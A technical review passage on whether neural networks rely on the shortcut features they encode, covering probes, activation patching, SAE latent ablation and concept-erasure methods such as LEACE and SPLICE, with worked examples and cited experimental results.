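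An engineer can easily build a network that encodes the background without relying on it, by adding the background to a representation as one extra number and giving that number zero weight in the readout. A probe could then predict the background perfectly, but changing the number would never change the network's prediction. In practice, deep feature reweighting leaves the Waterbirds network's encoding of the background unchanged but makes the network rely on it much less. Fel and colleagues achieved something similar by penalising a network during training if its class score responded to changes along an unwanted direction. On a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird, worst-group accuracy reached its ceiling, and the background could remain readable in the representation.

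### The indirect effect

The usual measure of reliance on part of a representation is its indirect effect. Let $m(x)$ be a number computed from the network's output on input $x$, such as the score for "waterbird" minus the score for "landbird". Let $\mathbf a$ be an internal quantity, such as the activation of one latent, and let $\mathbf a'$ be its value on a second input $x'$. In the version that Marks and colleagues use, the indirect effect is

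$$\mathrm{IE}(m;\mathbf a;x,x') = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathbf a=\mathbf a')\big) - m(x)$$

The term with "do" is the output when someone runs the network on $x$, replaces $\mathbf a$ with $\mathbf a'$, and runs the later layers on the new value. Researchers call this activation patching.

Marks and colleagues illustrate the indirect effect with the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", taking $m$ to be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". Suppose $m$ is −4 for the singular and 3 for the plural, a total difference of 7. If copying one neuron's activation from the plural run into the singular run raises $m$ from −4 to −2.5, the neuron's indirect effect is 1.5.

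When there is no second input, one can set $\mathbf a$ to zero, and the indirect effect is the effect of ablation. Marks and colleagues use this version for their classifier of professors and nurses. Running the network again for every latent would be slow, so they estimate the effects from gradients, as Guo and colleagues do. The simplest estimate was accurate for most latents but too small in the earliest layers. Averaging the gradient over several points between the two values worked better there.

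A feature can have a substantial indirect effect without changing the predicted class. Wang and Lu therefore measure reliance on a visual cue by how far the class score falls when they remove the cue from the picture. Counting only changed labels would miss a background that makes the network more confident in an answer it would have given anyway. This reliance could still matter on shifted data, where the object being classified, such as a bird, might be harder to see.

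### Counting objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what a single network encoded and what it relied on. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles on a grid, with one to ten objects per image, until it made no mistakes. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a vector, called a token, for each. An additional token, called CLS, collects information from the others, and the readout uses it to make the prediction.

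The researchers tested encoding by training linear probes to predict the total count from a single token. To test reliance, they used pairs of images, such as one with objects A and B and one with only A, and copied a token from one run into the other. If the predicted count moved towards the count for the image the token came from, the token had influenced the prediction.

In early layers, copying B's token into the image without B changed the count from one to two, as expected. In the middle layers, copying A's token had the same effect, even though A was present in both images, so A's token must have carried some information about the rest of the image.

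| Token | Layers | Could a linear probe predict the count? | Did copying the token change the count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Object | Final | Yes, above 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, above 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes, above 90% accuracy | Yes |

Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers the network is still moving information from the object tokens to the CLS token. Overwriting the CLS token there does little because later layers add to it again. By the final layers the transfer is over, so what remains in the object tokens no longer affects the prediction. If the readout uses only the CLS token, part of this follows from the network's design, because the object tokens cannot affect the prediction after the last exchange between tokens.

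The middle-layer tokens may have contained some information about the count, even though the probes performed poorly on them. Copying one token from a three-object image into a one-object image raised the count to two but never to three, so the token seems to have carried a partial signal. A nonlinear probe might also have found more. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images, but all the tests used one network and a very simple task.

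In this network, a probe-based search for shortcuts would wrongly select the final object tokens, where ablation has no effect, and miss the middle-layer tokens, where changing the representation changes the answer.

### Shortcuts that image classifiers encode without using

The same distinction applies to shortcuts in more realistic images. Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026), in *Representation Is Not Reliance*, searched a network trained on biased data for possible shortcuts, meaning visual patterns that predicted the label on biased data but not after the shift. They then looked for the same patterns in a network trained without the bias. The patterns were still separable there, and they again correlated with the label when the test data contained the shortcut. A network can therefore encode a shortcut even when using it would not have helped during training. Weakening the image regions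 that carried the shortcut did change how much the biased network's predictions depended on it.

Rane and colleagues traced this difference through the layers of their skin-cancer classifiers. The outline of a microscope lens took up a share of the early representations in both a network trained with it and one trained without it, because it was visible in the test images. The network trained without it filtered it out about four layers before the final scores, while in the other it kept a large share all the way to the prediction. Probing an early layer could not have distinguished the two networks. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work showing that medical classifiers also encode patients' age or sex without always making unfair predictions.

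### Accurate probes that point in the wrong direction

Even when the network does rely on an attribute, an accurate probe may pick a direction that has no effect. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace this to how people fit probes for numerical attributes. Along each principal direction of the representation, the probe's weight is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

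where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance between the representation and the attribute along that direction, $\sigma^2$ is the variance along it, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With no penalty, this is ordinary least squares.

Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the attribute, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Least squares gives them weights of 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second direction, where the representation hardly varies. A ridge penalty with $\lambda/n = 0.1$ changes the weights to 0.24 and 0.01. The covariance along such a low-variance direction may be sampling noise, or a real pattern that the later layers don't use.

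Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model that can complete sentences about a named person's birth year. They took pairs of people, such as one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and replaced the first person's component along the probe direction with the second person's. If the model used that direction for birth year, its predicted decade should have moved towards the 1980s. With the least-squares probe, the mean squared error between the predicted decade and the second person's decade was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With a suitable penalty, it was 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction they had optimised for its effect on the output.

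Yet the least-squares probe predicted birth year best, with a squared error of 0.067 compared with 0.251 for the penalised probe. Some of that advantage probably came from fitting noise, since the researchers fitted and scored the probes on the same 8,000 examples, with 4,096 components each. Noise can't explain the probe's advantage in their other experiment, in which a small transformer processed every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. There the least-squares probe's prediction error was about 42 times smaller than the penalised probe's, but its error under intervention was about 110 times larger.

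If ablating a probe's direction changes nothing, the network may still rely on the attribute, because the probe may have found the wrong direction. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the probe's training penalty by the effect of intervening on the direction, rather than by how accurately the probe predicts the attribute.

### Which latents drive an answer

A probe direction can affect the output even when the latents most closely aligned with it have little effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues studied this in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), using the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer incorrectly when labelling factual statements true or false. A probe direction at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. Removing this whole direction changed the model's answer for 18.1% of statements, so it did influence the output.

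The researchers then used an SAE with 16,384 latents to look for the responsible parts of the representation. They first ranked the latents by the size of $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v_i$, the alignment between the probe's weights and the latent's direction. They then ranked them by the average size of the gradient, with respect to the latent's activation, of the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 latents and 12 of their top 100. By chance, they would share fewer than one of their top 100 on average, so the rankings were only weakly related.

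Next they ablated sets of 16 latents and recorded how many answers changed and how much the probe's own output shifted.

| Latents ablated | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute most to the probe's output, counting both alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
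| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Ablating the best-aligned latents changed half as many answers as ablating the latents high in both rankings, even though it removed more of the representation's length (13.9%, compared with 5.7%). The best-aligned latents were therefore active, and the size of a change to the representation is a poor guide to its effect on the answers. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so ablation had not broken it.

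Taking activation into account worked much better than using alignment alone, which supports scores like the one Karvonen and colleagues use to choose latents to ablate. Tiwari and colleagues also argue that the latents high in both rankings account for most of the direction's effect. That is less certain, because ablating those latents barely changed the probe's output. The ablation may have changed the answers partly through other directions.

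Ablating more latents did not always change more answers. With latents from both rankings, the share of changed answers peaked at 31% when 96 latents were ablated and fell to 10% at 126, because the later additions pushed the answer in the opposite direction. Testing latents one at a time therefore can't show how much a model relies on the whole set.

An ablation can change many answers and still lower accuracy. In a test on 800 statements, ablating 16 of these latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. These numbers come from one layer of one model, but they show why accuracy has to be tested separately from reliance.

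### When detection survives a shift but the effect weakens

The argument for ablation holds only if the model relies on the feature in the new data, where the feature's role may be different. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) measured detection and reliance before and after such a change in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The test sentences describe two people going somewhere and one giving something to the other. For example, the correct continuation of "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" is "Mary".

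Munigety trained an SAE on the representation at the last word and found latents that were active when a particular name was the right answer. On average, the model scored the right name 3.73 higher than the other name. Ablating the latent for the right name reduced this margin by 0.89, or about a quarter. The rest presumably came from other parts of the representation. Ablating 15 of these latents together left the model correct on 98.4% of sentences, but most of the 15 would have been irrelevant to any one sentence because they responded to different names.

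The latents that were most selective for their name did not have the largest effects when ablated. The latent for "Eve" was 165 times as active when Eve was the answer as when she was the giver, and ablating it reduced the margin by 0.30. The latent for "Jane" was only 19 times as active, but ablating it reduced the margin by 1.16. Across ten latents, the correlation between the activity ratio and the effect of ablation was −0.56, which could be chance with so few latents.

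The reworded sentences had "arrived at" instead of "went to", and "it was Tom who handed" instead of "Tom gave". The latents still detected their names with an AUC of 1.00, and their activations were only 10–20% lower, but they contributed less to solving the task. The average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 (from 0.92 to 0.74 for "Mary" and from 0.78 to 0.18 for "Adam"). The model's margin fell less, to 3.22, so the average effect dropped from about 24% of the margin to 13%. The model still solved the task, apparently with much the same machinery, since an attention head that copies the right name had nearly the same effect as before.

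The perfect AUC is less impressive than it sounds, because the comparison sentences didn't contain the name. With a fixed threshold, the false-positive rate also rose from 1% to 4%. Even so, someone who checked only detection would have concluded that the latents worked as well as before.

The reason for the difference is visible in the gradient estimate of the effect of setting latent $i$ to zero:

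$$m\big(x\mid \mathrm{do}(f_i=0)\big) - m(x) \approx -f_i(x)\,\big(\mathbf v_i\cdot\nabla m(x)\big)$$

Detecting a feature depends only on its activation $f_i(x)$, but the effect of ablating it also depends on $\nabla m(x)$, the sensitivity of the output to changes in the representation, which the later layers determine. In Munigety's experiment, the activations fell by 10–20% and the effect of ablation fell by 53%, so the effect per unit of activation fell by an estimated 40–50%. An AUC can miss even a large drop in activation because it depends only on how the inputs rank by activation.

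If only a linear readout follows the latent, $\nabla m$ is the same for every input, and the effect depends only on the activation. The problem arises in earlier layers, where later computation can treat the same activation differently in different contexts. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found a related dependence on question format in several language models. They studied function vectors, which summarise a task from a few examples and drive the model's performance on it. The vectors extracted from open-ended questions were almost perpendicular to those extracted from multiple-choice questions about the same concept. The direction that controls the answer in one format may therefore be very different from the one that controls it in another.

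Suppose a latent detects water as well in new photographs as it did in the old ones, but ablating it has only half the effect it had before. The network may depend less on the background in the new photographs, in which case there is less error to correct. Or other latents may be carrying the background's influence, in which case much of the error will remain after ablation. Measuring how well the latent detects water can't distinguish these cases, but swapping the background in the new photographs can, because it measures the network's reliance on the whole attribute and not just on one latent.

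### Testing for reliance

Such a swap needs pairs of inputs that differ in the suspected feature and as little else as possible. These pairs are easy to make with the composite images of Waterbirds but harder to make with biographies, where exchanging only "he" and "she" may underestimate the network's reliance on gender.

Removing an object from a picture can also leave clues, as when a shoe is cut out of a photograph to test the background alone and the hole is still shaped like a shoe. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a test that avoids this by filling the hole with the dataset's average background. It tests the object and the shortcut separately, which is more informative than showing a network one animal's shape with another's skin, because that hybrid image reveals which cue the network prefers when the two conflict, but not how well it could do with either. A newer study,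 described in BIFOLD's *New Study Challenges Long-Held Assumption About How AI “Sees” Images*, instead suppressed one type of feature at a time and disputes the view that ImageNet networks are biased towards texture.

A test also needs control features, for which the right answer is known. Rane and colleagues added a timestamp to test images for a network that had never seen one in training. A linear probe assigned the timestamp more importance the more often it appeared with the microscope outline, which the network did use. A method that fails this check can't support a claim about a real shortcut. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents 130 image-recognition models built to depend on known attributes, which allow a larger check of the same kind.

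An intervention also needs controls. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) replaced a language model's internal state during step-by-step reasoning with one from a mention of a different candidate answer, which could change the answer the model mentioned next. A state from another mention of the same candidate left the next answer mentioned unchanged 98.2% of the time, and a meaningless change of equal size had almost no effect, so the result depended on the content of the replacement and not on the disturbance. But the model's final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any swap. The test has to measure the prediction people care about, because a feature can control one output and have little influence on another.

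Finally, someone has to measure the effect on the shifted data. Premise 3 rules out labelled examples from the new distribution, but measuring an indirect effect doesn't require labels because it only compares two outputs of the network. A few hundred unlabelled photographs from the new source could show whether ablating a background latent still changes the predictions there. Checking whether those changes make the predictions more accurate does require labels.

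## What it means to remove a feature

The fourth premise of the argument for ablation is that an engineer can remove a shortcut the network relies on without damaging the core feature. Researchers use "remove" for several operations, and two of them can lead to different predictions even when they target the same feature. Most of these operations also need data to determine what to remove. If the shortcut is correlated with the label in those data, the operation may remove part of the core feature as well.

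### Overwriting an activation

The simplest operations replace a single number, such as a latent's activation $f_i(x)$ on input $x$:

- Zero ablation sets $f_i(x)$ to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to $\bar f_i$, the latent's average over some dataset.
- Resample ablation sets it to $f_i(x')$, the latent's activation on another input $x'$ chosen at random.

Suppose a latent responds to water in the background. Its activation is 2 on a quarter of the training images and 0 on the rest, so it averages 0.5. The readout gives it a weight of 2 in the logit for "waterbird", the score that the classifier converts into a probability. Mean ablation fixes the activation at 0.5, so the latent contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the logit of every image, whereas it contributes nothing after zero ablation. If an image has a logit of 0.5 after mean ablation, the classifier gives it a 62% probability of being a waterbird.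 After zero ablation, its logit is −0.5 and its probability is 38%, so the predicted class changes.

In this example, zero ablation treats every photograph as if it had a land background, which favours "landbird". Mean ablation uses the frequency of water in the training images. If half of the new images show water, the average over those images is 1, and using that value would raise every logit by another point. Raising every logit by the same amount does not change how the classifier ranks the images, so it has the same effect as moving the decision threshold. But it can change the accuracy on each class considerably, so accuracy may fall after ablation only because the researcher chose a poor constant.

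The choice also matters if nonlinear layers follow the latent. Mean ablation sets the water latent to 0.5, a value it never has on a real image, so the later layers receive an input unlike those in training. Resample ablation uses only values that occur on real images, but it makes the prediction random. A quarter of the time, the image would receive the activation of a photograph with water, which adds 4 to its logit. Averaging over many random choices reduces this noise but requires many runs of the later layers.

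### Projecting out a direction

A shortcut may correspond to a direction in the representation instead of a single activation. If $\mathbf u$ is that direction, scaled to length one, projecting it out gives

$$\mathbf h' = \mathbf h - (\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf h)\,\mathbf u$$

This is zero ablation of the component along $\mathbf u$. Adding back the component's average, $(\mathbf u\cdot\bar{\mathbf h})\,\mathbf u$, turns it into mean ablation.

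Projection removes everything along $\mathbf u$, including any part of the core feature that lies in the same direction. If the shortcut direction is (1, 0) and the core direction is (0.6, 0.8), their cosine is 0.6. Projection then reduces the core direction to (0, 0.8), which is 0.8 of its original length. In general, a cosine of $c$ leaves $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the length, so a cosine of 0.95 leaves only 0.31.

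A readout refitted after the projection can use all of the remaining 0.8. If the readout is instead frozen with its weights along the original core direction, its response to the core feature falls from 1 to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Any other features the readout uses then gain influence relative to the core feature.

### Subtracting a latent's contribution

Ablating an SAE latent removes less than a projection does. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, uses the standard form, which subtracts only what the latent contributed:

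$$\mathbf h' = \mathbf h - f_i(\mathbf h)\,\mathbf v_i$$

The SAE's error term stays in place. Replacing $\mathbf h$ with the sum alone would also remove everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, and any change in accuracy could come from that loss.

With the same two directions, a shortcut of strength 2 and a core feature of strength 1 give the representation 2 × (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). Projecting out the shortcut direction leaves (0, 0.8), which loses the core feature's 0.6 in the first coordinate. If the SAE has one latent for each feature and gives both the right activations, subtracting the shortcut latent's contribution removes only the shortcut's 2 and leaves the whole core feature, (0.6, 0.8). This advantage depends entirely on how well the SAE has separated the two features.

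### Concept erasure

Overwriting an activation or projecting out one direction may leave other traces of the attribute. Concept erasure aims at a stronger result, in which no classifier of a stated kind can predict the attribute from the representation. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection for linear classifiers:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the representation, and call its weight vector $\mathbf w_1$.
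2. Project out $\mathbf w_1$, so that this classifier gives the same score to every input.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, project out its weight vector $\mathbf w_2$, and continue until no classifier does better than guessing the most common value.

Each new weight vector is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so after $m$ rounds the whole operation is

$$\mathbf h' = \Big(\mathbf I - \sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\mathbf w_j\mathbf w_j^\top}{\|\mathbf w_j\|^2}\Big)\mathbf h$$

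where $\mathbf I$ is the identity matrix. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on vectors that represent English words, with the aim of removing gender associations. Before the procedure, a linear classifier could tell male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%. A small nonlinear network could still do so with 85.0% accuracy, so most of the information was still there in another form. This matters less just before a linear readout than in an earlier layer, where the rest of the network could use what remains.

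The 35 rounds may be unnecessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, projected out a single direction, the difference between the two groups' average representations. This protected against linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds did and changed the rest of the space less.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explain why one direction can be enough. They prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at the attribute $z$, under any convex loss, if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of $z$. An equivalent condition is

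$$\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf h', z) = \mathbf 0$$

which means that no coordinate of the representation has any covariance with the attribute. One half of the proof is short. If the averages are equal, then every linear score has the same average in each group. With a convex loss, replacing the scores in a group by their average never increases the loss, and a classifier that gives every group the same score is a constant guess.

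Many edits satisfy this condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the representation least, measured by average squared distance. For an attribute with two values it can be written as

$$r(\mathbf h) = \mathbf h - \frac{\boldsymbol\sigma^\top\boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf h-\bar{\mathbf h})}{\boldsymbol\sigma^\top\boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol\sigma}\,\boldsymbol\sigma$$

where $\boldsymbol\sigma = \mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf h, z)$ points along the difference between the two group averages, $\boldsymbol\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the representation and $\bar{\mathbf h}$ is its average. The numerator is the best linear estimate of how far the input's attribute is from its average. LEACE moves the representation along $\boldsymbol\sigma$ in proportion to that estimate. Like mean ablation, it leaves the overall average unchanged.

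Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from the language model BERT's representations of the *Bias in Bios* biographies. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. Gender and profession are only partly correlated in these data, and erasing gender reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly.

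Two methods with the same linear guarantee can damage a model by very different amounts. In another experiment, Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA-7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method that gives the same guarantee. Erasing random directions had almost no effect.

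The difference matters mainly when the rest of the network stays frozen. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that if two projections delete the same directions from the final representation, a linear readout refitted without a penalty on its weights makes the same predictions after either one. A frozen readout usually does not, because the projections can move the representation to different places. Their own method, SPLICE, is meant for frozen networks and for readouts refitted with a penalty. It adds a second condition to that of LEACE, which is that the covariance between the representation and the label $y$ must stay exactly as it was:

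$$\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf h', z) = \mathbf 0, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf h', y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf h, y)$$

### When the attribute equals the label

These two conditions contradict each other if the attribute and the label are always the same. In the biased set of male professors and female nurses, $z = y$ for every example, so $\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf h', z) = \mathbf 0$ implies $\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf h', y) = \mathbf 0$. Any method that erases all linear information about gender from this set also erases all linear information about profession, and no linear classifier applied to the result can do better than a constant guess. SPLICE assumes this case does not occur.

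A small example shows what happens when the network is then tested on the balanced set. The representation has two coordinates, one for profession (+1 for professors, −1 for nurses) and one for gender (+1 for men, −1 for women), with equal random noise in each. A biased readout adds the profession coordinate to three times the gender coordinate and predicts "professor" if the total is positive. In the biased set, professors average (1, 1) and nurses average (−1, −1), so LEACE removes the component along (1, 1).

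| Person | Before erasure | Score | After erasure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | (1, 1) | 4 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Female professor | (1, −1) | −2 | (1, −1) | −2 |
| Male nurse | (−1, 1) | 2 | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| Female nurse | (−1, −1) | −4 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The erasure deletes the basis for the classifier's correct answers about male professors and female nurses, but leaves its errors about female professors and male nurses unchanged.

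A weaker correlation causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose gender matches profession in 87.5% of the examples and the two professions are equally common. The average man then has a profession coordinate of 0.75, and the difference between the averages for men and women points along (0.6, 0.8). This direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the profession axis, although the profession and gender axes are perpendicular. Projecting it out leaves only 0.8 × profession − 0.6 × gender. This is 0.2 for male professors and 1.4 for female professors, so gender still affects the result, but in the opposite direction.

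He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is general. Let $\pi_z$ be the share of examples with label 1 among those whose attribute has the value $z$, and let $\mathbf m_1$ and $\mathbf m_0$ be the average representations for the two labels after erasure. Suppose the averages no longer differ by attribute among examples with the same label. The difference between the overall averages for the two attribute values is then

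$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(\mathbf m_1 - \mathbf m_0)$$

LEACE requires this to be zero. If the attribute and the label are associated, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ differ, so $\mathbf m_1$ must equal $\mathbf m_0$, and a linear classifier cannot predict the label. Therefore, if LEACE leaves the label linearly predictable, it also leaves some linear trace of the attribute among examples with the same label.

He and colleagues therefore erase the difference between attribute values within each label separately. In an example with perpendicular axes, this would remove the gender axis and leave the profession axis intact. They tested the method on chest X-rays, where the label was a collapsed lung and the attribute was a chest tube, which treats that condition. The method recovered most of the performance lost with LEACE, and the traces of the chest tube it left within each diagnosis stayed within a margin they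 had set in advance. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a similar idea in some experiments, training each round's classifier on people from a single profession.

But erasing within each label requires examples of all four combinations, and the biased set of professors and nurses has only two.

### Probes that use the core feature

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) show in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe trained to predict an attribute can use the core feature even when this doesn't improve its accuracy. They consider a maximum-margin probe on a representation with separate coordinates for the core feature and the attribute, and assume that the attribute's coordinates predict it perfectly. If the core feature also correctly separates the examples nearest to the boundary, giving it a small weight increases the margin, so the probe always uses it.

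Projecting out such a probe's weight vector mixes the two features. Suppose the gender probe has a weight of 0.6 on profession and 0.8 on gender, and that positive values mean "professor" and "man". A male professor at (0.5, 2) moves to (−0.64, 0.48), and a female professor at (0.5, −2) moves to (1.28, −0.96). A classifier that uses only the profession coordinate was right about both before the projection. Afterwards it misclassifies the man, and its answers depend on gender. Later rounds of projection cannot undo this, and Kumar and colleagues prove that enough rounds can remove everything from the representation.

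They tested iterative nullspace projection on classifiers that did not use the unwanted attribute, so removing the attribute should ideally have no effect. They trained each classifier only on examples with one value of the attribute, such as sentence pairs without negation words. They then kept the classifier frozen and varied how often the attribute matched the label in the data used to fit the projection.

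On MultiNLI, where the task was to detect contradictions and the attribute was negation, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance at every nonzero level of correlation. On two Twitter datasets, with the author's gender and race as the attributes, accuracy fell below 60%. On artificial sentences, accuracy fell to 50% at every level of correlation, though more slowly when the correlation was weaker.

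Stopping early did not solve the problem. With the artificial sentences and an 80% match, accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds. By then, changing only the attribute shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. The procedure had made the classifier rely on the attribute, which the original classifier did not do.

The worst damage in these experiments came from many rounds of projection, which LEACE avoids. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT, 20 rounds of nullspace projection deleted 360 dimensions, while LEACE deleted 17. But LEACE also removes part of the core feature if that feature is correlated with the spurious one in the data used to fit LEACE. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any removal method on a classifier known not to use the spurious feature, to see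 whether its predictions change.

### Estimating both features together

In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) address this problem by looking for the core and spurious features together. Their method fits two linear classifiers to the same representations, one for the attribute and one for the label, and requires their weight vectors to be perpendicular. This makes the attribute classifier less likely to use the core feature, because the label classifier uses that direction.

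One pair of directions is usually not enough, so the method repeats the search. It sets aside each core direction it finds before looking again for a spurious one. A direction counts as spurious only if it passes two statistical tests. It must predict the attribute better than a constant guess does, and better than it predicts the label. The second test is the main difference from nullspace projection, which removes any direction that helps predict the attribute.

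Holstege and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds in which bird and background were correlated to different degrees. They applied each removal method to the last representation, fitted a new readout to the biased data, and tested it on images whose background was independent of the bird.

| Training images with matching background | No removal | Nullspace projection | LEACE | Joint estimation |
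|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| 70% | 83.6% | 85.2% | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| 80% | 81.7% | 81.0% | 73.7% | 88.8% |
| 90% | 72.4% | 71.8% | 61.1% | 87.8% |

The numbers are worst-group accuracies, averaged over five runs. With a 90% match, LEACE made the classifier worse than no removal. The classifier's accuracy was 61.1% and 78.6% on the two groups whose background matched the bird, and 91.1% and 95.4% on the other two. A shortcut normally helps on the matching groups. This reversal is expected from the example with 87.5% matching, and Holstege and colleagues also attribute it to a mixing of the two features.

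Joint estimation also did best on CelebA, with 74.4% at a 90% match, compared with 55.3% for no removal and 59.6% for LEACE. On MultiNLI, with two exclamation marks as the spurious attribute, LEACE did better than joint estimation, scoring 67.6% to its 63.4%. Holstege and colleagues suspect that training had made the two features overlap in the language model's representation, which would break the assumption that they are perpendicular. In artificial data where the features were 75 degrees apart, joint estimation did slightly worse than with perpendicular features but still better than the other methods.

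These results are good evidence that removing a shortcut can do little damage to the core feature, at least in the last layer and when both are labeled. They don't test premise 5, because every method had a new readout. The approach also cannot work on the set of male professors and female nurses, because the attribute there equals the label. No direction predicts one better than the other, so none can pass the second test.

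### Choosing features by their meaning

The perfect correlation comes from the fitting data, so a method can avoid it by getting its directions from other data. An SAE usually learns its dictionary from general text or images, without labels. General text includes male nurses and female professors, so gender and profession vary separately, and the SAE may learn separate latents for them. A person can then look at what each latent responds to, discard one that is active on "she" and "her", and keep one that is active on "patients" and "ward".

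That decision does not depend on how gender and profession are correlated in the biased set, so SHIFT, the method of Marks and colleagues, could in principle remove gender without removing profession, even though LEACE fitted to the same biographies could not. Ranking the latents by a probe attribution score on the biased set would make the choice depend on that correlation again, unless a person then checked what the latents mean.

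The same reasoning applies to directions found without an SAE. Earlier work on word vectors chose gender directions by hand, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Ravfogel and colleagues found gender information in dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions, so they argue that hand-chosen directions capture too little of it. Picking latents by their descriptions may similarly leave some of the shortcut in place.

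### Latents that mix correlated features

The approach also depends on the SAE having separated the features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with fewer latents than features tends to merge correlated features. The reconstruction error term in the training loss causes this merging, which they call hedging.

Suppose an SAE has one latent, and the data contain two perpendicular features, A and B, each of strength one. A appears alone in 30% of inputs, A and B appear together in 10%, and B never appears alone. A latent that points exactly along A reconstructs A perfectly but misses B, so the average squared error is 0.10. If the latent uses the same direction to read and write, and there is no sparsity penalty, the best direction is about 0.96 A + 0.29 B, which reduces the error to 0.07. The error is lower because the SAE captures some of B, although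 it now represents A slightly wrongly.

Now let A be "female" and B be "nurse", in data where every nurse is a woman. Someone who ablates this latent to remove gender also changes the signal for "nurse":

| Person | "Nurse" signal before | "Nurse" signal after |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 0.64 |
| Woman in another job | 0 | −0.28 |
| Male nurse | 1 | 0.92 |
| Man in another job | 0 | 0 |

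Nurses and others still differ by 0.92 within each gender. But the ablation lowered the signal for women by 0.28 relative to men in the same job, which put gender information into the direction that should carry only profession. A frozen readout would therefore miss some female nurses.

In experiments with a single-latent SAE, Chanin and colleagues found no mixing when the two features were independent. If the second feature appeared only together with the first, the latent included some of the second, and a stronger sparsity penalty did not help. If the features were only positively correlated, a strong enough penalty prevented the mixing. When the features tended to exclude each other, the latent included a negative amount of the second. An SAE with a latent for each feature learned correlated features correctly.

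To measure hedging in real language models, researchers added 64 new latents to trained SAEs and continued training. Old latents that each represented one feature should have hardly changed direction, while those that contained parts of features the new latents took over should have moved along the new latents' directions. The researchers subtracted movement along random directions to allow for noise. The old latents moved most in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some hedging remained even with 65,536.

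A much larger SAE brings a different problem, feature absorption, in which a latent for a general feature stops activating when a more specific latent is active. For example, a latent for American cities might not activate on New York and Detroit because each has its own latent. Ablating the general latent would then leave the feature in place for those two cities. Widening the SAE therefore makes ablation less likely to remove part of the core feature but more likely to leave part of the shortcut.

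Hedging depends on correlations in the SAE's training data, not in the biased set. Gender and profession are much less correlated in general text than in the set of male professors and female nurses. An SAE trained on the biased images or biographies would lose this advantage.

### The same ablation in a second autoencoder

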